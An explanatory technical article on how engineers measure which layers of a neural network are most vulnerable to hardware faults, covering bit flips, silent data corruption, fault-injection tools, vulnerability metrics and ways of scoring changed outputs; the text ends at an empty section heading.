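# Measuring which layers of a neural network are most vulnerable to hardware faults

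## Hardware faults and what layer vulnerability means

Layer vulnerability measures how much each layer of a neural network contributes to the chance that a hardware fault changes the network's output. Engineers usually estimate it by fault injection. They deliberately corrupt a value inside a trained network as it runs, then compare the result with the golden run, which is the fault-free run on the same input. They repeat this many times in every layer to rank the layers from most to least vulnerable. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2017) was one of the first large studies of this kind on accelerators, the specialised chips that run neural networks.

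### How a bit comes to be wrong

Chips store each bit as a small electric charge or as the state of a tiny circuit, and a passing particle can disturb it. Cosmic rays produce showers of neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits an atomic nucleus inside a chip can release charged fragments. Traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging emit alpha particles. Both the fragments and the alpha particles can leave stray charge that turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the chip and disappears when the chip writes a new value in that place.

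A voltage droop is a brief dip in the chip's power supply. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so a signal can arrive after the clock tick that should have captured it, and the circuit stores a wrong value. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues name particle strikes and voltage droops as the causes of the short-lived errors they study in *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*.

Some chips are defective. *Silent Data Corruptions in Computing* (Macieira, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper from Intel, AMD, Arm and the University of Athens, describes small delay faults, in which a flaw slows a signal by a fraction of a clock cycle. The delay does no harm on a path with time to spare, but on a tight path it produces a wrong value, often only under a particular mix of voltage, temperature and workload. Some defective chips pass factory tests because the test equipment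 holds voltage and temperature steady. Others pass because the flaw is still too small when tested and grows with age.

Silicon defects now seem to cause more errors in data centres than particles do. Meta (2025) puts soft errors at about one fault per million devices and silent errors, which are often caused by silicon defects, at about one per thousand. Neither figure comes with a time span, so the comparison is rough, but the thousandfold difference is large enough that silent errors are probably still more common.

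Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as one caused by a particle strike, corrupts a value once. A permanent fault stays in the circuit and can corrupt every operation that uses that circuit. The standard model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a wire always reads 0 or always reads 1. It has no effect when the correct value matches the stuck one. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes intermittent faults, which come and go with heat, load or power.

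Hardware faults differ in how many values they corrupt. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated stuck-at faults in a detailed model of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Faults in its control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one processor block, while faults in the arithmetic units typically corrupted far less. Most layer rankings are based on a much milder event, a transient error in a single value.

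Memory often has protection against these faults. An error-correcting code stores a few redundant bits beside each piece of data, which the hardware uses to detect changes when it reads the data. The common scheme corrects one flipped bit and detects two, according to Altenbernd and colleagues, but it can miss three or more. This works because a memory should return exactly what was stored, whereas a multiplier produces a new number that has no stored copy to check against. Checking the multiplier means repeating the work or carrying checksums through it, and Tung and colleagues put the overhead of plain repetition at two times for detection and three times for correction. Designers therefore tend to protect the large memories and leave much of the arithmetic logic unprotected. Small buffers next to the arithmetic units can also be unprotected, since error-correcting codes have high overhead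 on memories that the chip reads in small pieces.

A fault that leaves the program's output unchanged is benign, or masked. The hardware may correct a fault, or detect it without being able to repair it. If the output is wrong and no check reports a problem, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). For image classifiers, researchers most often count an SDC when the top-ranked class differs from that of the fault-free "golden" run, which they call a mismatch.

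### Layers, activations and number formats

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. Weights are the numbers fixed by training. Activations, also called neurons, are the numbers a layer computes for each input.

In a convolutional layer, the main kind in image networks, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the input. At each position, the hardware multiplies the weights by the input values under them and adds up the products. Each multiplication and its addition make up one multiply-and-accumulate (MAC) operation. The sum is one activation, and the activations from one filter form a plane called a feature map. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input.

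Simpler operations sit between these layers. A rectifier, or ReLU, sets every negative value to zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. At the end of a classifier, softmax turns the final scores into probabilities that add up to one. Cross-entropy loss measures how well those probabilities fit the right answer. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so a probability of 0.83 gives a loss of about 0.19, and a probability of 0.11 gives about 2.21.

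Hardware stores each of these values in a fixed number of bits. The 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds the digits. The 8-bit integer format, INT8, has only 256 levels, spread over a range that engineers choose beforehand. A flipped bit in FP32 can barely change a value or make it extremely large, whereas a corrupted INT8 value stays within the chosen range.

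### One wrong activation, followed forward

Suppose a fault in an early convolutional layer raises one activation from 1 to 4 (the numbers are invented). If the next max-pooling window also contains a 6, pooling passes on the 6 and the error disappears. The error also disappears if the fault changes a value from −5 to −2, because the rectifier turns both into 0.

If the 4 survives, the next layer multiplies it by a weight, and trained weights are mostly small. A weight of 0.02 reduces the excess of 3 to 0.06, which is then added to many other products. But the error also spreads, because a 3×3 filter uses the faulty activation at up to nine positions. A layer with 256 filters can therefore produce 2,304 slightly wrong activations. Another 3×3 layer widens the patch to 25 positions in each feature map, and a fully connected layer carries the error to every output in one step.

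Masking can begin even before an activation is complete. Later additions mask a fault in a running sum, according to *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026), a study of GPU matrix multiplication.

Li and colleagues measured these effects in 2017 in AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They flipped bits in the arithmetic units, injecting 3,000 faults for each storage latch, and compared the activations with those of a fault-free run. Pooling or rectifiers masked 84.36% of the faults on average before the error reached the last layer. Only about 5.5% of the errors that reached it changed the final ranking of classes.

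The same experiment shows that counting wrong activations is a poor guide, because the outcome depends mostly on the size of the error that reaches the end of the network. A bit-by-bit comparison there gave an error rate of 19.38% for faults that began in the first convolutional layer and 1.63% for those from the fifth, since early faults had more room to spread. Yet faults in the first two layers were much less likely to change the top class than faults in the layers after them. Both of these layers end in a normalization step, which averages a faulty value with its correct neighbours and so turned a large error into many small ones. In the networks without such a step, the distance between faulty and correct activations stayed roughly flat from layer to layer.

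AlexNet's fully connected layers had higher probabilities, because they spread a fault to all activations and act almost directly on the scores. But a layer's position alone does not predict how vulnerable it is, which is a good part of the reason for measuring vulnerability layer by layer. Mahmoud and colleagues found the earlier layers of ResNet50, a 2015 image network still common in tests, generally more vulnerable, though their vulnerability figure also depends on how much arithmetic each feature map needs. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports that the first layer of the language model Llama3.2-3B had an error rate near 0.3 and later layers had far lower rates.

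An error that reaches the final scores changes the predicted class only if it overcomes the margin, the gap between the two highest class probabilities. If the fault-free run gives "car" 83% and "truck" 11%, a fault that leaves "car" at 58% and "truck" at 36% changes the loss but not the prediction. Mahmoud and colleagues found that images with a margin below 0.01 had a mismatch rate as high as 18% in ResNet50, compared with an average under 1% across all their networks and images.

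Other measurements are of the same order of magnitude. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on the 2017 work, collected results for about a dozen image and driving networks. The chance that one transient error changed the output ranged from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The underlying studies used different number formats and injected errors at different levels of the hardware, so the results are better evidence for the general size of the effect than for comparisons between networks.

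### Vulnerability as a product

A layer can be risky because faults often land in it or because the faults that land there do harm. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, put the two together. For each component *i* of a network they multiplied the origination vulnerability $O_i$, the chance that a hardware fault lands in that component, by the propagation probability $P_i$, the chance that an error already there changes the network's output:

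$$V_i = O_i \times P_i$$

Adding up the components gives the vulnerability of the whole network, and dividing by that sum gives each component's relative vulnerability:

$$V_{net} = \sum_i V_i \qquad\qquad R_i = \frac{V_i}{V_{net}}$$

They treated each feature map as a component and summed the vulnerabilities of a layer's feature maps to get the layer's vulnerability. They set $O_i$ to the feature map's share of all the MACs in the network and estimated $P_i$ by fault injection.

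An invented network with three layers shows what the product does.

| Layer | Share of MACs ($O$) | Propagation probability ($P$) | Vulnerability ($V$) | Relative vulnerability ($R$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.2% | 0.0012 | 48% |
| B | 10% | 1.0% | 0.0010 | 40% |
| C | 30% | 0.1% | 0.0003 | 12% |

An error in layer B is five times as likely to change the output as an error in layer A. Layer A still ranks first because it does six times as much arithmetic.

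The MAC share only approximates $O_i$, which depends on the chip. Using it assumes that the memories are protected, so errors start in the arithmetic, and that every MAC is equally likely to go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues also assumed that a faulty MAC corrupts exactly one activation, and they left a finer, hardware-specific estimate of $O_i$ to later work. If the faults of interest strike stored weights, the natural measure is each layer's share of the stored bits, and the ranking may differ.

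Many papers report the propagation probability alone and call it vulnerability. *PVF*, by Jiao, Lin and colleagues at Meta (2024), defines a parameter vulnerability factor as the probability that a corruption in a given weight, or group of weights, leads to an incorrect output. It is modelled on the architectural vulnerability factor from processor design, the probability that a fault in a given hardware structure causes an error in a program's output. Jiao and colleagues ran 100,000 injections per layer in LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, and found the first convolutional layer the most vulnerable by this measure. But that layer has only 150 weights and the first fully connected layer has 30,720, so if faults strike stored bits at random, the fully connected layer is hit about 205 times as often. Jiao and colleagues point out this imbalance. Anyone reading a table of layer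 vulnerabilities has to check whether it gives the propagation probability alone or also accounts for how often faults hit each layer.

Neither quantity is a failure rate. Both start from the condition that a fault has occurred, and neither contains any information about how often that happens. To get failures per hour one also needs the hardware's raw fault rate. Li and colleagues computed it as a sum over hardware components:

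$$\text{FIT} = \sum_{c} (\text{raw rate}) \times (\text{size of } c) \times (\text{SDC probability of } c)$$

FIT stands for failures in time, and one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. One estimate of the raw fault rate, extrapolated to a chip generation with 16-nanometre features, is 20.49 FIT per megabit of storage. The main on-chip buffer of Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, would hold 784 kilobytes at that scale, a little over six megabits, so faults would occur in it at about 125 FIT. For AlexNet, 0.16% of those faults changed the top class, giving 0.20 FIT. For ConvNet, a five-layer network with ten output classes and no normalization, 69.70% did, giving 87.47 FIT. The strictest level of ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, allows less than 10 FIT for the entire chip that runs the network. With the same hardware and raw fault rate, buffer faults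 alone put ConvNet far over that limit, while AlexNet uses a fiftieth of it.

Ranking layers by vulnerability often doesn't require the raw fault rate. If the rate is the same everywhere, doubling it doubles every layer's failure rate and doesn't change the order. The raw rate matters when some layers run on better-protected hardware than others.

### Who needs the ranking, and why nobody tests every fault

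One of the main uses of the ranking is deciding which hardware should run each layer. Meta describes mapping vulnerable layers to resilient hardware and resilient layers to unprotected hardware, because making hardware resilient takes up chip area, uses more power or reduces speed. Jiao and colleagues report that their factor guided decisions about error handling in MTIA, Meta's own AI chip. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) uses layer-by-layer sensitivity scores to guide how a network is split across the hardware in small devices outside the data centre. Designers of cars and medical devices can use a ranking to choose which parts of the network to duplicate first, since computing everything twice takes a lot of extra compute.

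In principle, one could rank the layers exactly by trying every fault. ResNet50 has 11,113,984 activations per image, which makes about 89 million possible single-bit flips in INT8 and about 356 million in FP32. Mahmoud and colleagues used 40,000 images to analyse their networks. Trying every INT8 flip on every one of those images would take about 3.6 trillion runs, or more than a century at a thousand runs a second. Allowing any two INT8 bits to flip together raises the count for a single image to about four thousand trillion.

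Despite faster hardware, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, still call testing every possible fault intractable for modern models. They completed such a test for activations on ResNet8, a very small relative of ResNet50, using 5,000 small images. For anything larger, researchers have to choose a sample of faults, and they must first decide what kind of fault to inject.

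## Choosing which values to corrupt and how

A fault model specifies what an injection corrupts, how, and for how long. The usual model flips one random bit in one random activation during one inference. Each part of this model represents something physical, and some alternatives change the measured mismatch rate by a factor of 20 or more.

### What each choice stands for

Corrupting an activation imitates an error in the unit that multiplies and adds, or in the register that holds its result (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023, *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*). Corrupting a weight imitates an error in memory. A wrong activation affects one input, whereas a wrong weight can affect every input until the chip reloads it. The hardware also reuses a convolutional weight at every position of a feature map, so if a filter slides over 56×56 positions, one bad weight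 can spoil 3,136 activations per input.

Two studies found weights more vulnerable to bit flips than activations. When Li and colleagues flipped bits in the small memories that hold AlexNet's weights, the top class changed 3.17% of the time, about 20 times as often as when they flipped bits in the main buffer, which holds feature maps. In *Ares* (2018), Reagen, Gupta and colleagues flipped random bits at rising rates in six networks and found activations up to 50 times as resilient as weights.

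Researchers flip a single bit to simulate a particle striking one storage cell. In dense memories, one particle can flip two or three neighbouring cells, so some campaigns flip adjacent bits together. An error inside a multiplier can corrupt several bits of its output, which researchers simulate by replacing the activation with a random value. The result then depends on the range they draw that value from. Gräfe and colleagues recommend bit flips for realistic simulation.

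Adding random noise is a poor substitute for any of these. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chipmaker AMD, compared bit flips with bell-curve noise of the same variance in an image generator. Image quality was 28 to 40 decibels lower with the flips than with the noise, so the squared error was roughly 600 to 10,000 times as large.

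An injected fault can be transient, like one caused by a particle strike, or persist from one input to the next, like one caused by a worn memory cell. Reagen and colleagues studied persistent memory faults first, reasoning that they set a lower bound on what a network can tolerate. Persistent arithmetic faults are harder to use for ranking layers, because a broken multiplier computes parts of every layer that runs on it. Injecting the fault into one layer at a time measures each layer's sensitivity but doesn't reproduce what the broken chip would do.

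The number format determines what a flipped bit does to a value, so the test has to use the same format as the target chip. Choosing the bit uniformly at random suits particle strikes, which can hit any cell. A delay fault affects one circuit path that feeds particular bits, so it repeatedly corrupts the same positions. Testing each bit position separately takes more runs, but engineers can later reweight the results to fit a chip's error pattern.

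### A flipped bit in numbers

An ordinary FP32 number has the value

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times 2^{\,e-127} \times (1+f)$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $e$ is the stored exponent and $f$ is the fraction held in the mantissa. The number 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its stored exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping different bits of it gives very different results:

| Bit flipped in 0.75 | New stored exponent | New value |
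|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 126 | 0.75000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 126 | 0.5 |
| Sign bit | 126 | −0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 127 | 1.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 62 | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 254 | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

If exponent bits are numbered from 0, starting at the lowest, flipping bit $k$ multiplies or divides the value by $2^{2^k}$. That factor is 2 for $k = 0$, 16 for $k = 2$, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for $k = 7$. Exponent bits have the largest effect on magnitude because changing all the fraction bits together changes the value by less than a factor of 2.

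The direction of the flip also matters. Flipping a bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the value, so the error can't be larger than the value itself, but flipping a bit from 0 to 1 can cause a much larger error. Every FP32 number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its highest exponent bit, and the activations of trained networks cluster near zero, so flipping that bit makes most of them enormous and turns 1.0 into infinity.

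In INT8, a layer whose activations run from −4 to 4 has a step size of 4/127, or about 0.0315, so the hardware stores 0.75 as 24, which is 00011000 in binary. In the usual signed encoding the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −104, which represents about −3.28. This error of 128 steps, half the range of the format, is the largest a single flip can cause.

A range check compares each activation with the limits seen in fault-free runs. On this layer it would catch 2.6 × 10³⁸ but accept −3.28, which is a normal value there. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that range checks are hard to use with INT8 because most normal values already fill its whole range.

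Li and colleagues tested such a check by recording each layer's fault-free range, widening it by 10% and flagging any value outside it. Across AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, in three floating-point formats and one wide fixed-point format, the check caught 92.5% of the faults that changed the top class. It cut the accelerator's estimated failure rate from 8.55 to 0.35 failures per billion hours in FP32, and from 2.63 to 0.79 in 16-bit floating point (FP16). They left out their two narrow formats because errors in those formats look like normal values. In later work they replaced the alarm with Ranger, which clamps out-of-range values back into range. In their 2025 retrospective, they report that Ranger made eight networks 3 to 50 times as resilient with no loss of accuracy.

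An FP32 campaign without a range check mostly measures how layers respond to very large values, which also affects the layer rankings. If the deployed system clamps its activations, the injector should clamp them too.

### The 2017 accelerator experiments

The experiments behind those range checks are still the fullest test of how number format, bit position and layer interact. Besides AlexNet and the small ConvNet, Li and colleagues used CaffeNet, which is almost the same as AlexNet, and NiN, which has twelve convolutional layers and no fully connected ones. All but ConvNet have 1,000 output classes.

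The researchers had no access to the circuit designs of real accelerators, so they modified Tiny-CNN, an open-source simulator, and matched each line of its code to the hardware that would run it. For faults in the arithmetic, they used a simple model of a multiplier, an adder and the latches between them, a structure shared by nine published accelerators. Buffers differ between designs, so they modeled those of one accelerator, Eyeriss. Each run flipped one bit, and each buffer type received as many random faults as each latch. They left out faults in control circuits, main memory and logic that stores nothing.

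The number format mattered more than anything else the study varied. The study tested 64-, 32- and 16-bit floating point and three fixed-point formats, in which the binary point has a set position. One 32-bit fixed-point format has 5 bits before the point and covers roughly −32 to 32, while another has 21 bits before the point and reaches about two million. In AlexNet, 7.19% of faults changed the top class with the wider-range format, 240 times the rate with the narrower one. The rate with 32-bit floating point was 0.38%.

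In CaffeNet, flipping the same high bit changed the top class 26.65% of the time in the wide format and 0.22% of the time in the narrow one, because that bit represents at least half a million in the wide format and no more than 16 in the narrow one. If a network never needs values above a few hundred, the extra range makes it more vulnerable without any benefit.

In tests of NiN in FP32 and FP16, only flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the output, and flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. FP16 has five exponent bits and a maximum finite value of 65,504, so its errors are smaller. NiN's propagation probability was 1.62% in FP32 and 0.28% in FP16. In AlexNet with FP16, 80% of the erroneous values that changed the top class fell outside the layer's fault-free range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones.

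The layer results depended on the network's design. CaffeNet repeated AlexNet's pattern of low rates in the two normalized layers and higher rates after them, while the rates in NiN and ConvNet stayed fairly flat across the convolutional layers. Li and colleagues attribute the rise in AlexNet and CaffeNet partly to the narrower range of values in later layers. AlexNet's first layer produces values between about −692 and 663, and its last between about −5.5 and 15.8, so an erroneous value of 100 is within the first layer's normal range but far outside the last layer's. These rates are propagation probabilities and are not weighted by each layer's share of the arithmetic.

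Much of this has held up in the later experiments that the retrospective collects. Most of them corrupted the finished activation, which doesn't require a model of the chip, and several used INT8, which the 2017 experiments did not include. Newer injection tools include PyTorchFI, TensorFI and BinFI. BinFI searches for the bits whose flips change the output.

The retrospective lists as a key finding that faults in later layers are more likely to change the output. That fits AlexNet and CaffeNet, but in NiN the likelihood was flat across layers. The retrospective also calls the two 32-bit fixed-point formats floating-point and gives the gap between them as 260 times, while the 2017 paper gives 240.

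### Which bits matter in newer models

In July 2026 Mubarik and colleagues published a much broader test of bit position, covering 16 models, including language models, image generators and ResNet-50. They tested FP32, FP16 and BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps FP32's eight exponent bits but has only seven fraction bits. In the main test they flipped one bit position in every value of the targeted part of the model. They counted how many of the lowest bits they could corrupt this way, one position at a time, before quality fell past a set limit, which for image classifiers was a loss of one percentage point of accuracy.

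In the most sensitive models, the lowest 6 bits in FP16, 4 in BF16 and 15 in FP32 were safe to flip. Text-to-image models set the FP16 and BF16 limits. ResNet-50 had 11, 8 and 24 safe bits, respectively. These include the whole fraction and the lowest exponent bit, so its accuracy held even when a flip doubled or halved every value.

Above the safe zone, quality can collapse within a bit or two. Mubarik and colleagues measured this in the language model Llama-3 8B using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity was 6.64 without faults, 7.01 with bit 11 flipped in 1% of the FP16 values, and 98.6 with bit 12 flipped instead. They place the spike at the boundary between fraction and exponent, but the exponent in FP16 starts at bit 10. For this model the spike comes two bits higher, where a flip changes a value by a factor of 16, and flips that changed values by smaller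 factors had little effect.

Flipping a bit in every value is a stress test. If a network survives the corruption of a low bit everywhere, a single flip of that bit is almost certainly harmless. But a collapse after thousands of high-bit flips is weak evidence of how likely one such flip is to change the output. With random bit flips instead, quality stayed within 1% of normal in all 16 models as long as no more than one value in 10,000 was corrupt, and it fell quickly near one in 1,000.

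They also varied the kind of fault. When they flipped two or three adjacent bits, the safe zone shrank by at most one bit for each extra flip, because the highest corrupted bit decides the outcome. Faults in the low fraction bits were just as harmless when the bits were stuck at 0 or 1. Forcing the sign bit to 0, however, made every attention score positive and could raise perplexity more than 1,500-fold. Forcing it to 1 raised perplexity less than 1.1-fold, since most of those scores are already negative or near zero.

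If a network behaves like ResNet-50, 24 of the 32 bits in FP32 hardly matter, so a layer campaign that samples bits uniformly uses three quarters of its injections on faults that don't change the top class. A campaign can instead inject mostly into the high bits and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Bires and colleagues also group injections by the value they hit, since the same flip can be harmless in one value and serious in another.

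### One flip that corrupts a whole layer

All the formats so far give each number its own bits, but some newer formats save space by sharing some bits across values. In block floating point, a group of values shares one exponent, and each value stores only a sign and a fraction. In AdaptivFloat, each value has its own small exponent, but the layer shares an offset that moves the representable range up or down. These shared numbers are metadata, and a bit flip in one changes every value that depends on it.

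In *GoldenEye* (2022), Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues tested ResNet50 and DeiT-Base, an image classifier built from attention layers. They made 1,000 single-bit flips in each layer's data and another 1,000 in its metadata, and recorded the average change in the network's loss. Metadata flips did much more damage, most of all in block floating point, where they used one exponent for an entire layer. Flipping that exponent's third-lowest bit would make every activation in the layer 16 times too large or too small.

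Bit flips in the data did less damage. With block floating point, the layers looked similarly vulnerable to these flips because individual values no longer had exponent bits. The sign bit mattered more than in ordinary floating point because each value had fewer other bits. AdaptivFloat was more resilient on average, except in the last layer, whose values were spread too widely for the format to represent well.

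Here too, the frequency of faults matters as well as the severity of each flip. Suppose a layer has 100,000 six-bit values and a shared five-bit exponent. A random bit flip in that storage would hit the exponent about once in 120,000 times. Mahmoud, Tambe and colleagues observe that protecting one register is much easier than protecting a whole array. If a designer protects the register holding the exponent, layers can be ranked on data flips alone. Otherwise, a campaign has to inject faults into the metadata separately and weight the result by how often faults land there.

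### Does the ranking survive a change of fault model?

If every fault model gave the same ranking, the choice would matter only to people who need absolute rates. In *HarDNN* (2020), Mahmoud and colleagues reported that the relative vulnerability of feature maps changed little between the error models they tried. They later published figures for three error models that each corrupt a single activation in AlexNet but differ in what replaces it.

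| Error model | New value of the activation | Total vulnerability of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random FP32 value | Anything up to the largest magnitude seen in fault-free runs | 0.0155 |
| Random INT8 value | Any 8-bit value | 0.0116 |
| Single INT8 flip | The original with one bit changed | 0.0062 |

The total varied by a factor of 2.5, but each feature map's share barely changed. The reported difference was less than 0.0001%, which is hard to take literally. The reference ranking used 12,288 injections per feature map. At the 0.8% propagation probability that the 2025 retrospective lists for AlexNet in INT8, that gives fewer than a hundred mismatches per map, a count that varies by about 10% between repeats. It is safer to conclude that any difference was too small to detect.

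They call it "a limited study", and the three error models are also more similar than they appear. The FP32 model caps its random values at the normal range to imitate a system with a range check, which removes the very large exponent errors that dominated the 2017 results. All three also weight each layer by its share of MACs, which makes their rankings more similar regardless of the injection results.

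The *GoldenEye* results suggest that the ranking of layers by vulnerability can change when the injected errors differ more. In the same two networks, data bit flips affected the layers similarly under block floating point, but the last layer stood out under AdaptivFloat. It is also risky to apply one network's results to another, because vulnerability stayed flat across the layers of NiN but rose across those of AlexNet.

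The three-model test indicates that for image classifiers of this kind, with one corrupted activation inside the normal range, flipping a bit and drawing a random value probably give similar rankings. This finding does not cover weights, persistent faults, shared exponents or unclamped floating point. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared software models only with each other, so agreement among them can't show that any one matches what a physical fault does to an activation. The factor of 2.5 difference in the total still matters to anyone who needs a failure rate.

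### How an injector reaches a layer

Most injection tools work inside the software that runs the network. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks, lets a programmer attach a function called a hook to any layer. Whenever the layer finishes its computation, PyTorch calls the hook and passes it the array of activations. An injector's hook changes one number in that array, and the next layer uses the corrupted data.

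To inject a fault, a tool might first run an image through the network without faults and keep the output as the golden run. It then picks a target, say layer 12, feature map 40, row 7, column 3, bit 30. On the second run, the hook on layer 12 reads the activation at that position, flips bit 30 and writes the value back. The tool compares the two outputs, removes the fault and picks another target. To rank layers, it fixes the layer and chooses everything else at random, then repeats this for the next layer.

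Weights are known before the run starts, so a tool can corrupt them without a hook. It edits the stored weight, runs the network and restores the original. The tool by Gräfe and colleagues has a setting that keeps a corrupted weight in place for one image, a batch or the whole test set, so a campaign can simulate either brief or lasting memory faults.

Graphics processors usually emulate an unusual number format by computing in FP32 and rounding. Flipping a bit of the FP32 value would then test the wrong format. *GoldenEye* converts the chosen activation to the bits it would have on the target chip, flips one of them and converts the result back.

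The tools differ mainly in convenience. *Ares* injects faults in Keras, an earlier library, and slowed the network by a factor of less than 3.5, compared with up to 488 for older tools that track a program as it executes. PyTorchFI keeps a list of positions, and its hook corrupts the value at each one, as *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) describes. *MRFI* (2023) lets the user choose layers and fault types in a readable settings file. PyTorchALFI, by Gräfe and colleagues, draws and saves all the faults before the campaign starts, so an engineer can replay the same faults after changing the network.

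A hook has access only to a layer's final output, so it can't inject a fault into a running sum partway through a multiplication or into a control circuit that sends data to the wrong place. Injecting faults into processor instructions or a simulated circuit can reproduce more of these faults, but Gräfe and colleagues consider hardware simulation impractical for large campaigns on models with more than ten million parameters. Nearly all layer rankings start from a changed activation, mainly because this is faster, but this approach doesn't measure how often a real fault produces that particular change.

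## Deciding what counts as a changed output

Researchers usually count an injection into an image classifier as a mismatch if the top-ranked class is wrong afterwards. "Wrong" can mean that the class differs from the one in the fault-free "golden" run or from the true answer, and the two definitions can give very different mismatch rates for the same injections.

### The golden run and the true label

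Li and colleagues (2017) and Bires and colleagues (2026) compared the corrupted run with the golden run, which has no injected fault. Under this rule, an injection counts if it changes the top class, whether or not the fault-free answer was right. The other rule compares the corrupted run with the image's correct label in the dataset. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud and colleagues describe mismatch by one rule and, a few lines later, by the other.

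The label rule and the golden-run rule always agree on an image that the network classifies correctly without a fault, because the golden run's answer is then the same as the label. They can disagree on an image that the network gets wrong. Suppose the label is "truck" and the golden run gives "car". If the fault has no effect, the answer is still "car", which counts as a changed output under the label rule but not under the golden-run rule. If the fault changes the answer to "truck", it counts only under the golden-run rule. If the answer becomes a third class, such as "bird", it counts under both.

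The label rule mostly measures the network's ordinary mistakes when it is applied to every image. The INT8 version of ResNet50 correctly classifies 75.79% of test images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection with 1,000 classes, so its label mismatch rate is about 24% before anyone injects a fault. In a 2025 retrospective, Li and colleagues estimate that one activation error has about a 0.25% chance of changing this network's output, which is roughly a hundredth of the mismatch rate.

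Mahmoud and colleagues avoided the problem in their later paper by injecting faults only on images that the network first classified correctly. For AlexNet in INT8, which is right 56.04% of the time, this excludes about 44% of the test set. They argue that what happens to wrong answers doesn't matter when the goal isn't to improve accuracy. That is reasonable if the question is how often faults spoil right answers. But a deployed system can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and a fault can matter even when the answer was already wrong, since mistaking a truck for a bird is probably worse than mistaking it for a bus. Wrong answers also probably have smaller margins, so the excluded images may be the ones whose outputs faults change most easily.

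Excluding images that the fault-free network misclassifies gives each network its own set of test images, which makes comparisons between networks less fair. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) therefore reports two rates. The "absolute" rate uses one fixed set of correctly classified samples for all models, and the "relative" rate uses each model's own set. Rankings of layers within one network aren't affected, because all its layers are tested on the same set.

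### Other ways to score a classifier

In 2017 Li and colleagues scored each fault injection in four ways. SDC-1 counts an injection if the top class differs from the golden run's. SDC-5 counts it only if the new top class was not among the golden run's top five. SDC-10% and SDC-20% count it if the top class's confidence moves by more than 10% or 20% of its golden-run value. For example, a golden-run confidence of 0.80 would have to fall below 0.72 or rise above 0.88 to count as SDC-10%.

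The choice of criterion made little difference in the networks with 1,000 classes, but the four rates were far apart in ConvNet, which has ten. With so few classes, a new top class had a good chance of already being in the top five, so the SDC-5 rate was low, while confidence shifts were common. The agreement between rates in the larger networks may depend on the size of the errors. An unclamped exponent flip can push almost any of 1,000 classes to the top, but a smaller INT8 error seems more likely to promote the runner-up, which SDC-5 would not count.

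An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can affect a ranking of layers. For each of two layers, an engineer runs the same 1,000 images and injects one fault per image. Without faults, the network gets 800 of the images right.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer becomes wrong, new class in the old top five | 10 | 2 |
| Right answer becomes wrong, new class outside the old top five | 2 | 6 |
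| Wrong answer becomes right | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Same class, confidence moves by more than 10% | 20 | 60 |
| **Score:** differs from golden run, all images | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| **Score:** differs from golden run, first-correct images only | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| **Score:** differs from label, all images | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| **Score:** SDC-5, first-correct images only | 0.25% | 0.75% |
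| **Score:** class change or confidence shift, all images | 4.2% | 6.9% |

Layer A is more vulnerable by both golden-run scores, and layer B by the other three. Subtracting the fault-free error rate of 20% from the label scores gives the accuracy drop, which is 0.6 percentage points for layer A and 0.8 for layer B. Layer A's drop is smaller because six of its faults corrected a wrong answer, offsetting half of the twelve that made a right answer wrong.

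Accuracy drop suits faults that stay in place, since a corrupted weight affects the whole test set. It also suits campaigns that corrupt many values at once. For example, *RAPID-DNN* scores layers by their average accuracy drop and gives every eligible weight or activation its own small chance of corruption in each trial. With one brief fault per image, the drop is usually a fraction of a percentage point, so it matters more that newly correct predictions offset some of the newly wrong ones.

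Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, turned accuracy under faults into a single expected value, which they call resiliency accuracy:

$$RA = \sum_j p(j)\,A(j)$$

Here $A(j)$ is the network's accuracy over the test set with a fault at site $j$, and $p(j)$ is the chance that a fault lands there, which serves as the origination vulnerability. The expected accuracy drop is the fault-free accuracy minus $RA$. $RA$ measures how well the network performs once a fault has occurred, whereas a mismatch rate measures how often its answer changes. Computing $RA$ exactly takes a lot of computation, because every fault site needs a run over the entire test set.

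### Masked, safe, critical or crashed

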